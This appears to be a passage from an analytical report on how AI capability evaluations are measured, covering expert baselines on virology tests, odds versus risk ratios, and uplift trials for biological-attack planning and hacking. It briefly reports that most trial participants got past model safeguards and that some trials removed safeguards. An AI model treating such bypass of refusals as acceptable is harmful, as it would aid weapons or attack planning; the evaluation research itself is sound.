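| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI using METR's data, since late 2024 | mainly software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
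| METR, November 2026, in Faisal | mainly software, with longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The choice of starting date alone makes a large difference to the estimates, as the two Lyptus figures show. The estimates since 2024 fairly consistently show fast progress. They are much less useful for judging what a given model can do, because horizons differ so much between suites. Lyptus gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about three hours on hacking tasks with a budget of two million tokens, a quarter of METR's figure for the same model.

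METR's new suite contains much longer tasks because the old one had become too easy for the best models. But according to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Evaluators can pay experts to spend a week on each task, which is expensive, or estimate the times, which makes the scale less certain at the task lengths the newest models can handle.

### Testing models on the same tasks

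Evaluators can avoid most of these adjustments by giving every model the same tasks under the same conditions. AISI and CAISI did this in July 2026, when they jointly tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. The table combines their results with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
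|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is too large to be due to chance. Kimi K3 achieved 0 full exploits out of 41, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 9%. The leading models averaged 20, and a single model with that score would have an interval of 34% to 64%.

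Kimi K3's lead of 7.8 points over GLM-5.2 is less clear-cut, and here the shared tasks help a lot. If both models find the same tasks hard, much of the variation between tasks cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. With $n$ shared tasks, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each model's scores across tasks, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two models' scores, the standard error of the gap is

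$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 30 percentage points. If the models had attempted two unrelated sets of 41 tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points, and a 7.8-point lead would be inconclusive. With the same 41 tasks and a correlation of 0.8, the margin is about 6 points, small enough to say that Kimi K3 is probably better at this kind of task.

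UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on their common cyber scale, but with a wider error bar than the other models. Because of how they had to host the model, they ran only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The other models' estimates drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. Kimi K3's position therefore depends on the assumption that skill at developing exploits predicts other hacking skills well, and a confidence interval doesn't normally account for that assumption being wrong.

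Shared tests can also become saturated, as ExploitBench did in September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%.

Comparisons between models can stay the same even when the test changes in ways that would alter the scores. AISI matched each open-weight model to earlier closed models with similar results, using 70 tasks and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It got the same matches when it used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens. Its finding that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models on these tasks therefore depends less on the test setup than the models' success rates do.

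### Skills that the tasks leave out

Reweighting, item response theory and time horizons can't account for a skill that no task requires, because there are no results on that skill to weight or fit. Joint testing doesn't help either, since every model in The Last Ones, for example, faces the same lack of defenders.

METR's November suite included some tasks that call for judgment, which its older tests had largely lacked. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the results good enough, Faisal reports, even though the same generation of models could complete week-long tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found much the same when it tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including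 the two at the top of its capability index.

The difference can be very large. Faisal cites an analysis by the writer and investor Ramez Naam of internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam put the 80% horizon on the companies' real work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave roughly 5 and 11 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough, and none of this work was hacking. But a similar gap could exist between AISI's self-contained exercises and real attacks, and no statistical adjustment to the exercise results would reveal it.

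The remedy is to add the missing tasks, and AISI has said it will add active defences to its cyber tests. It would then have to run older models on the new tests before anyone could identify a trend.

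## Scores stated relative to human experts

Evaluators can also make scores comparable by giving human experts the same tasks and reporting how far the model scores above or below them. The experts' score, called the expert baseline, helps readers who have never seen the test but have some idea of what a biology PhD can do. But the comparison depends as much on the experts' score as on the model's, and on many biology tests the experts get more than half of the questions wrong.

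### Three ways to say 90%

"90% better than experts", "90% correct" and "better than 90% of experts" sound alike but mean different things. Suppose experts average 44% on a test. A model that is 90% better than that average scores about 84%, while a model that is 90% correct is 105% better than the average. A model that is better than 90% of experts could have almost any score, depending on how much the experts' scores vary. If only one expert in ten scores above 60%, a model that scores 61% is better than 90% of experts but only 39% better than their average.

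In the opening summary of its Trends Report, AISI describes AI systems as "up to 90% better than human experts" at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The main text puts the best systems almost 90% above experts and adds "absolute score 44%". The chart's caption makes clear that 44% is the experts' score on the test's biology questions, though a reader of the main text could easily take it for the models' score.

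AISI's numbers also show that "relative" means a ratio, because adding 90 percentage points to 44% would give an impossible 134%. On a broader set of biology questions, AISI puts 2022 models at −0.4 relative to an expert baseline of 38%, and subtracting 40 points from 38% would give a negative score.

| AISI's result | Expert score | Model score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, 2022: 40% below experts | 38% | about 23% | −15 points |
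| Biology questions, 2025: 60% above experts | 38% | about 61% | +23 points |
| Biology troubleshooting, 2025: almost 90% above experts | 44% | just under 84% | almost +40 points |

If experts score $e$ and a model scores $m$, the relative improvement and its highest possible value are

$$R = \frac{m-e}{e}, \qquad R_{\max} = \frac{1-e}{e}$$

A model that scores 100% does 163% better than experts who score 38%, but only 56% better than experts who score 64%. Experts scored 64% on one of AISI's image-based troubleshooting tasks, so no model could be "90% better than experts" on that task.

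Errors in the expert baseline also change the reported percentage. If another group of experts had averaged 40% on the troubleshooting questions, a model's score of 84% would be 110% higher than theirs. If they had averaged 48%, it would be 75% higher.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Several developers use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop it. Virologists also reviewed one another's questions. They aimed for practical problems whose answers nobody could simply look up online. SecureBio says the test targets methods that could be misused but leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

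OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the expert baseline comes from 36 virologists recruited by SecureBio, who averaged 22.1%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that this score is for questions in the experts' own sub-areas. The virologists could also use the internet.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the virologists. By April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0%, and SecureBio placed it in the "100th percentile", above every expert who took the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the next model, which also beat every expert.

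| Score on the VCT | Compared with the average expert | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|
| 30.8% (a strong expert) | 39% better | 78% |
| 43.8% (o3) | 98% better | 94% |
| 52.0% (GPT-5.5, pre-release) | 135% better | all |
| about 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | about 144% better | all |

One could truthfully describe o3 as nearly twice as good as the average virologist, better than 94% of virologists, or wrong more than half the time. The percentile stops distinguishing between models once they outscore the best expert, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same percentile, as would a model that answered every question correctly.

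The 94% figure means that o3 outscored 34 of the 36 experts. If those experts were a random sample of virologists, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of all virologists o3 would outscore would run from 82% to 98%. Even if a model outscored all 36, one in ten virologists might still do better than it.

Luck also affects individual experts' scores, because many of them answer only some of the questions. Suppose every virologist had a 22% chance of getting any question right, and each answered ten. About 5% of them would get at least half right by luck and so beat a model that scored 44%. The model would rank above only 95% of the experts, even though it was more able than all of them. In another SecureBio test, of very rare biological knowledge, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio still put the model in the 100th percentile, which seems sensible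 because two answers are weak evidence of ability.

AI Frontiers wrote that several models outperform most virologists "in troubleshooting practical work in wet labs". The test is narrower than this description because it requires people and models only to judge written statements about laboratory problems, sometimes with the help of an image, and not to make an experiment work.

### How a low expert score enlarges the ratio

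When experts average only 22.1%, a model can easily look several times better. The average is low partly because the designers wanted hard questions. If experts score 22% on a set of hard questions and a model scores 44%, the model's score is 100% higher. If the test also included an equal number of routine questions, on which the same experts scored 90% and the same model 95%, the averages would be 56% and 69.5%, and the model's score would be only 24% higher.

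The VCT's all-or-nothing marking, which gives credit only for picking out exactly the true statements, also has a large effect. If someone judges each of $k$ statements correctly with probability $q$, and the judgments are independent, they get the whole question right with probability $q^k$. The ratio between a model and an expert then becomes

$$\frac{q_m^{\,k}}{q_e^{\,k}} = \left(\frac{q_m}{q_e}\right)^{k}$$

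On questions with seven statements each, an expert who judges 80% of the statements correctly gets 21% of the questions completely right, which is close to the real expert average. A model that judges 90% of the statements correctly gets 48% of the questions completely right. The model is 12.5% better than the expert at judging statements, but its published score is 128% higher.

All-or-nothing marking can still be reasonable, because one bad piece of advice can ruin an experiment, and partial credit could make a poor adviser look good. But readers can infer little from the 128% about how much more the model knows.

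The experts also worked under tighter limits than they would in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models or ask colleagues. In their own trial, Zhang and colleagues gave novices with AI up to 90 minutes per VCT question, so the extra time partly explains why these novices beat the experts.

Another OpenAI test gives some idea of how much colleagues might help. It has 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about practical knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI's system card for the older model o1 gives two expert baselines. The median expert scored 57%, but taking the experts' most common answer to each question gave 80%, even though they hadn't discussed the questions. Every model tested at the time beat the median expert, but none beat the pooled answers.

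GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on this test, which is 11% better than the median expert and 21% worse than the pooled answers. A malicious novice with no expert contacts might care more about the first comparison, since the model could give better advice than one typical specialist. The second comparison is more relevant to whether the model could replace a research team.

### Which experts, and which of their scores

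Evaluations use "expert" for people with quite different experience. AISI's baseline for its biology and chemistry questions comes from PhD holders or people it considers equivalent, including professionals with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Some of the questions are about laboratory techniques, which a policy specialist may never have used. For one of its troubleshooting tests, OpenAI recruited PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. A model could score above experts in AISI's evaluation and below them in OpenAI's just because OpenAI's experts had more relevant experience.

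Evaluators also choose which expert score to use. For several tests, OpenAI compares its models with an expert at the 80th percentile. On the VCT, it uses the 78th-percentile score, rounded to 31%. GPT-6 Astra's 55.8% is 80% higher than this threshold but 152% higher than the average expert's score.

Scoring refusals differently can change the comparison again. OpenAI also reports an adjusted score that counts refusals as correct answers, as a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. This raises GPT-6 Astra's VCT score to 63.1%, or 186% above the average expert. SecureBio tested a pre-release version, excluded refused questions, and got 57.8%, or 162% above the average expert. On the 60 multiple-choice questions, the adjustment raises the score from 63% to 90%, which moves the model from well below the pooled experts to above them. OpenAI attributes some of the large jumps in its adjusted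 scores mainly to safety training, which made the model refuse more often, rather than to greater ability.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the VCT, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's own results. That is nearly the same as the 57.8% SecureBio reported for GPT-6 Astra, but 1.6 points above OpenAI's unadjusted figure for that model and nearly six points below its adjusted one. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on how refusals in OpenAI's test are scored.

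### Troubleshooting tests that disagree

AISI found in 2025 that every frontier model it tested beat experts at troubleshooting. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was still below its expert threshold on ProtocolQA, which tests the same general skill.

| OpenAI's test | Expert threshold (80th percentile) | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
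| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

The disagreement between the three tests comes more from variation in the experts' scores than in the model's. GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted scores differ by about 14 points across the tests, while the expert thresholds differ by 23 points. Experts do best on ProtocolQA, where the model does worst.

The tasks help explain why experts scored lower on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA, part of a collection of biology tests called LAB-Bench from the research organisation FutureHouse, introduces serious errors into common published protocols, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. Someone who has worked in a laboratory has a good chance of knowing the protocol or noticing the mistake. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves,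 changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and introduced subtler errors. Other experts then had to troubleshoot a stranger's unpublished method.

The model's lower score on the published protocols, which it had probably seen in training, is harder to explain. The answer format may be part of the reason. ProtocolQA was originally multiple-choice, and Epoch AI considered LAB-Bench largely saturated in that form. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require written answers, so the model can no longer guess or recognise the right option. It might also lose marks for a reasonable fix that differs from the one in the answer key. But TroubleshootingBench has short written answers too, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Written answers are not always harder either, since models do better with them on the VCT than when they have to pick out the exact set of true statements.

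On ProtocolQA, GPT-6 Astra probably falls short of a strong expert, but the evidence that it falls short of a typical one is weak. OpenAI's threshold is the score of a strong expert, whereas AISI compares models with an overall baseline for its experts. On the VCT, the strong expert's score was about nine points above the average. If the gap were the same on ProtocolQA, the average expert would score about 45%, close to the model's adjusted score. With 108 questions, the model's score has a 95% margin of error of about nine points, and the threshold is based on only 19 scientists.

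AISI's troubleshooting questions and ProtocolQA can therefore both be sound tests. A summary stating that models have "surpassed experts at troubleshooting" should identify the test and the group of experts, because a reader could find a published result that supports the opposite claim.

### What developers' biology tests cover

Comparing models with experts helps judge danger only if the test measures something an attacker would need. Epoch AI examined this question after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 by reviewing what eight AI companies had published. It found no biology results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

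Epoch AI thought the VCT was much more informative than the other common question sets, because it targets practical know-how that people rarely write down. It was more doubtful about ProtocolQA. An attacker could download the correct version of a published protocol, so the ability to repair a deliberately damaged copy may not matter much. Epoch AI also thought that questions in a third set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, often resembled those in a science quiz.

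Many of the other evaluations were too poorly documented to judge. In one Anthropic trial comparing people with and without AI, the group without AI scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that. Epoch AI asked whether this meant a score of 125%, which nobody could reach if the scale stopped at 100%. Anthropic had not published the scale. Epoch AI accepted that some secrecy was necessary to avoid helping attackers, but did not think this explained such omissions.

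The review also corrected Anthropic's claim that the VCT was saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. Epoch AI replied that the best score was then only 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement, and later scores of around 58% confirmed this. Some of the remaining questions are so specialised that experts may not agree on the answers. The highest achievable score may therefore be below 100%, but nobody can work it out from expert scores.

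Sceptics of AI-enabled biological weapons object that written tests leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. The VCT baseline gives them some support. The virologists who averaged 22% can still do virology, so much of their ability must lie outside the test. A novice with a model that scores 58% has better answers to these questions than the virologists did, but lacks their training and equipment. Epoch AI took the objection seriously but thought it could be overstated. Virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and some people already have access to laboratories.

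Epoch AI concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but it largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic had claimed only that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous, which it had been able to do for every earlier model. The earlier models' failures on the tests had been a reason for confidence, and that reason did not apply to Claude Opus 4 because it passed.

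This argument is weak for ProtocolQA, because a model's failure to repair a protocol that anyone can download was never a good reason for confidence. It works better for the VCT, because a novice whose experiment fails for no obvious reason needs advice from somewhere. Its strength also depends on how burdensome the precautions are. A small chance of a catastrophe may justify stricter safeguards, but a claim that amateurs can now make biological weapons would need much stronger evidence.

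OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-6 Astra. Adjusted for refusals, the model's scores were above the expert thresholds on three of four tests, including the VCT. The exception was ProtocolQA. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat the model as highly capable in biology, and said that laboratory studies of how much it helps people might eventually change that conclusion.

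## Uplift ratios and the comparison group

A model that outscores experts on a written test may still make little difference to the people who use it. Uplift trials measure that difference by comparing them with a group that has no AI. Anthropic gives its comparison groups basic internet access because it considers the internet the most easily accessible alternative.

### Three ways to compare two success rates

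Let $p_0$ be the success rate without AI and $p_1$ the success rate with it. The risk difference subtracts them, the risk ratio divides them, and the odds ratio divides their odds:

$$\text{RD} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \text{RR} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

If 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, the risk difference is 20 percentage points, the risk ratio is 3 and the odds ratio is about 3.9. "Risk" is a term from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness. Odds are the number of successes per failure, so a 20% success rate has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

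Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. Turning one back into a success rate requires the rate in the comparison group:

$$p_1 = \frac{\text{OR} \times p_0}{1 - p_0 + \text{OR} \times p_0}$$

An odds ratio of 4.7 can describe very different results.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
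|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24 points | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 1.6 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points | 1.1 |

When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so "4.7 times as likely" is nearly right. When the comparison group succeeds 50% of the time, it is badly wrong, because 4.7 times 50% is an impossible 235%. The risk difference best shows how many extra successes to expect. In the top row, there would be one extra success for about every 28 people given AI, compared with one for about every three people in the third row.

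### AISI's 4.7

The figure of 4.7 comes from the Trends Report. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group using only the internet. AISI does not give the two success rates alongside this result, so readers can't tell which row of the table it resembles.

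The width of the interval allows a rough guess. In a simple comparison of two groups that each write $n$ protocols, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,p_0(1-p_0)} + \frac{1}{n\,p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

If AISI's interval is a 95% interval, its standard error is about 0.26. If 1% of the internet group's protocols succeeded, a trial would need about 1,800 protocols per group to be that precise. It would need about 220 if 10% succeeded, and about 160 if 50% did. AISI is unlikely to have collected thousands of protocols, so the internet group's success rate was probably well over 1%, and "4.7 times as likely" would overstate the effect. But this calculation fails if participants wrote several protocols each or AISI adjusted for their backgrounds, so it is a poor substitute for the actual success rates.

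The ratio also depends on the score at which a protocol counts as feasible. Suppose scores on AISI's ten-point scale follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and AI raises the average from 3 to 4. With a cut-off of 4, the success rate doubles from 25% to 50%. With AISI's cut-off of 5, it rises from 9% to 25%, or 2.8 times. With a cut-off of 7, it rises about sixfold, from 0.4% to 2.3%. AI adds one point in every case, but a stricter definition of success often produces a larger ratio.

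### The 4.16 figure

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 biology novices for their study of eight task sets. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions from six of the sets over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI on longer computer-based tasks, with time limits of up to 13 hours. People in the AI group could consult several models and compare the answers.

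The headline result was that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. These figures are odds ratios, as the interval's label in the results section shows. The same section reports that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which makes novices with AI about three and a half times as accurate. This fits an odds ratio of 4.16, which would raise 5% to 18%, while multiplying 5% by 4.16 would give 21%. If the 5% is exact, the interval corresponds to accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%.

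On Scale AI's website, Zhang and colleagues repeat "4.16 times more accurate" without mentioning that the figure is an odds ratio. If novices normally score 25% on a test, a reader who multiplied that score by 4.16 would expect 104%, whereas the odds ratio implies 58%.

Zhang and colleagues give both groups' scores in the text for only four tasks and show the rest in charts. The differences and ratios below follow from those scores.

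| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| One task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 | 17 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 | 0.8 |

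For three other sets, the text gives only the AI group's scores: 25.3% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 42.2% on LAB-Bench and 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets.

The pooled odds ratio of 4.16 can exceed the roughly fourfold gain on the pathogen test, which Zhang and colleagues call "the most extreme case", because that gain is a risk ratio. The odds ratio on the same test is 6.1. The fourfold gain is also not the largest risk ratio, since the virology scores differ by a factor of 5.4. The geometric mean of the four odds ratios in the table is about 5.0, and smaller effects on the other sets could easily bring the pooled figure down to 4.16.

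Which task AI seems to help with most also depends on the measure. The Virology Capabilities Test has the largest ratio, but the gain in percentage points is nearly three times as large on the agentic task.

The pooled figure also depends on the mix of tasks. Of the 206 written questions, 140 came from three sets with all-or-nothing marking, which tends to produce low scores and large ratios. All the written answers came from the same ten people. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have used AI better than a typical novice would.

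### What the comparison group could use

The internet group in this study had to avoid the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. This kept AI help out of the comparison group, but few people now search the web that way. A study of how much a new model adds to what anyone can already do should arguably give the comparison group the older models too. The measured uplift would then probably be much smaller.

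Long-Form Virology, the only set on which AI did not help, shows how much the comparison group's resources can matter. The researchers gave everyone a published paper describing the main method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the two groups scored about the same. If they are right, much of AI's value in a task like this comes from finding the right source, and a trial that supplies the source won't measure that value. The evidence is thin, though, because this was a single task with about 15 participants, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

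### When AI does better alone

Novices with AI often scored lower than AI alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the 25.3% that novices with AI scored. On LAB-Bench, the best model alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the researchers could pick the best one after seeing the scores and the novices could not. But many novices would probably have done better on these tests by copying a good model's answer.

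A trial's uplift depends on how well its participants use AI. It can rise as people get more practice, even if the models don't change, and a trial with inexperienced AI users may understate what a determined person could achieve.

Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, ahead of the best model's 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lead to the back-and-forth between person and model, but leaked answers may explain some of it. A few participants had found questions from this test online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

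The study's other widely quoted figure is that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting past safeguards. An AI system read the participants' notes, and the 89.6% are those whose notes showed no sign of difficulty. Some of them may never have met a refusal, or may not have mentioned it. The percentages in this analysis only fit a total of 77, but the study had 57 participants, so the unit was probably one person's work on one task set.

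### Developers' biology trials

AI companies have run smaller trials of their own. In OpenAI's 2024 study, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, half with GPT-4 and half with only the internet. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as mild uplift at most, and not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

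In Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The AI group used Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, apparently not counting older studies such as OpenAI's.

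Anthropic's later trials gave virology tasks to biologists with PhDs. For Mythos Preview, *RSP Evaluations* gives average scores of 0.27 for the comparison group and 0.68 for the highest-scoring condition, which used the model as an agent.

| Model tested | Participants | Outcome | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 50 experts, 50 students | accuracy of written answers, 10-point scale | – | +0.88 and +0.25 points |
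| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 8–10 contractors per group | graded acquisition plan | 1.70 | about +18 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 8–10 contractors per group | graded acquisition plan | 2.53 | about +38 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | biologists with PhDs | virology task | 1.97 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | biologists with PhDs | graded virology protocol | 2.5 | +41 percentage points |

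The differences for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 use the comparison group's score of 25%, which Epoch AI cites.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are the easiest pair to compare, because the task, the grading and the kind of participant were the same. But the groups were tiny. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the true average for the nine-person comparison group could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Dividing Opus 4's 63% by those values gives ratios from 6.3 down to 1.6, before allowing for chance variation in the Opus 4 group's score. AI probably did help, since 38 points is a large gap even for groups this small, but the groups are too small to justify the second decimal place in "2.53".

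The uplift ratio fell from 2.53 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but the newer model was not necessarily less helpful. The tasks differed, and biologists with PhDs may well score higher without AI than the contractors did, which would lower the largest possible ratio. Readers also need the starting scores to compare OpenAI's gains in points with Anthropic's ratios, because a gain of 0.88 points is an increase of 44% from a score of 2 but only 15% from a score of 6.

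In the Mythos Preview trial, protocols from participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. That is 35% fewer, but a protocol with even one critical failure may not work. If such failures occurred independently, about 1.4% of the Mythos Preview protocols would have none, compared with 0.14% for Opus 4.6. The same result could therefore be reported as a modest reduction in errors, a tenfold increase in flawless protocols, or a failure rate of nearly 100% for both models.

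### How much uplift counts

Amazon's trial was much larger than any of these. Gupta and colleagues had 527 people with limited training each write a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. In biology, 45 people worked with only the internet, 49 had Amazon's unreleased model from the start, and another 45 wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model.

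Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count uplift as material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its range, the rise was statistically significant, and both conditions held for writing a plan from scratch and for revising one. They found no material uplift in biology and found it only in the radiological field. After Amazon added safeguards, a retest showed none there either.

Amazon's threshold is a difference in percentage points, whereas Anthropic's threshold in the Opus 4 trial was a ratio of five. The rise from 25% to 63% with Opus 4 was nearly four times the size Amazon requires but only half the ratio Anthropic required. A rise from 1% to 6% would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's. For a catastrophic outcome, the smaller rise could matter more, since it would multiply the number of successful attempts by six. If a developer reports only whether a model crossed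 its threshold, readers can't tell whether that threshold was a difference or a ratio.

Expert judgment adds further uncertainty, because nobody can carry out the plans to see whether they work. In Amazon's trial, technical experts gave AI-assisted biology plans an average 7% chance of getting as far as releasing the agent, while specialists in how attackers operate gave them 25%. These trials test only planning, whereas Hong and colleagues had their 153 novices do the physical work.

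### Trials of hacking with and without AI

Controlled trials of hacking are rarer, and the early ones had weak designs. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta recruited 62 employees, half of them security experts. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Because everyone used the AI second, its effect is mixed up with the effects of practice, tiredness and any difference in difficulty between the two challenges.

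The largest randomised trial, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND, ran from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, half of them using AI, attempted three chains of hacking tasks. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

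RAND's summary gives these gains without the completion rates. An 18-point gain could be a rise from 2% to 20%, a tenfold increase, or from 60% to 78%, a 1.3-fold increase. The true effect could also be zero. If novices made up half of each group and 20% of them succeeded without AI, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −2 to +38 points. A finding of "no significant uplift" therefore does not rule out a large effect that the trial was too small to confirm.

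Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI, so the trial could not detect a difference in completion rates on them. Aguirre and colleagues did find that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which suggests that it helped people start the chains more than finish them.

They also report that novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. This compares only people who finished, so if AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly instead of giving up, the ratio understates how much AI sped up the rest.

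A smaller trial in November 2026, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a much bigger effect. The researchers gave 40 people eight hours each for a penetration test, in which testers attack a network with permission to find its weaknesses. They paired participants with similar experience and randomly gave one of each pair an AI coding agent running an inexpensive DeepSeek model.

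All 40 people got into the outer part of the network, so by that measure AI made no difference. But 13 of the 20 people with AI found a weakness on an internal machine, compared with 3 of the 20 without. That is a difference of 50 percentage points, a risk ratio of 4.3, or an odds ratio of 10.5. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, ignoring the pairing, is roughly 2.3 to 49, so an effect clearly exists but its size is very uncertain.

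People with AI found a mean of 15.3 weaknesses, 2.7 times the mean of 5.6 for people without it. The median was 14 with AI and 2 without, or seven times as many. A few people without AI did extremely well, which raised their group's mean. One of them had the highest overall score in the trial.

Yu and colleagues also ran the AI agent by itself. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average person with AI, but never reached an internal machine. Unlike in many of the biology tests, people and AI together got further than either usually did alone, although one run is weak evidence of how often the agent would fail. AI also made people less careful about staying within the agreed scope. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI attacked targets outside that scope, compared with two without it.

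The two trials differ too much for their results to contradict each other. RAND's participants were less skilled and used chatbots from 2025, and half of those with AI encountered refusals. Yu and colleagues tested people with penetration-testing experience and chose a model that would rarely refuse.

Other studies offer weaker or narrower evidence. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues recorded 101 attempts by 38 novices at simple hacking tasks and found that those who received AI-written code got nearly one step further. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a competition in which about 73% of 120 teams with AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to set up an agent may already have been more skilled. The percentages also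 exclude registered teams that never attempted a challenge, and counting those teams as failures would lower the rates to about 56% and 33%.

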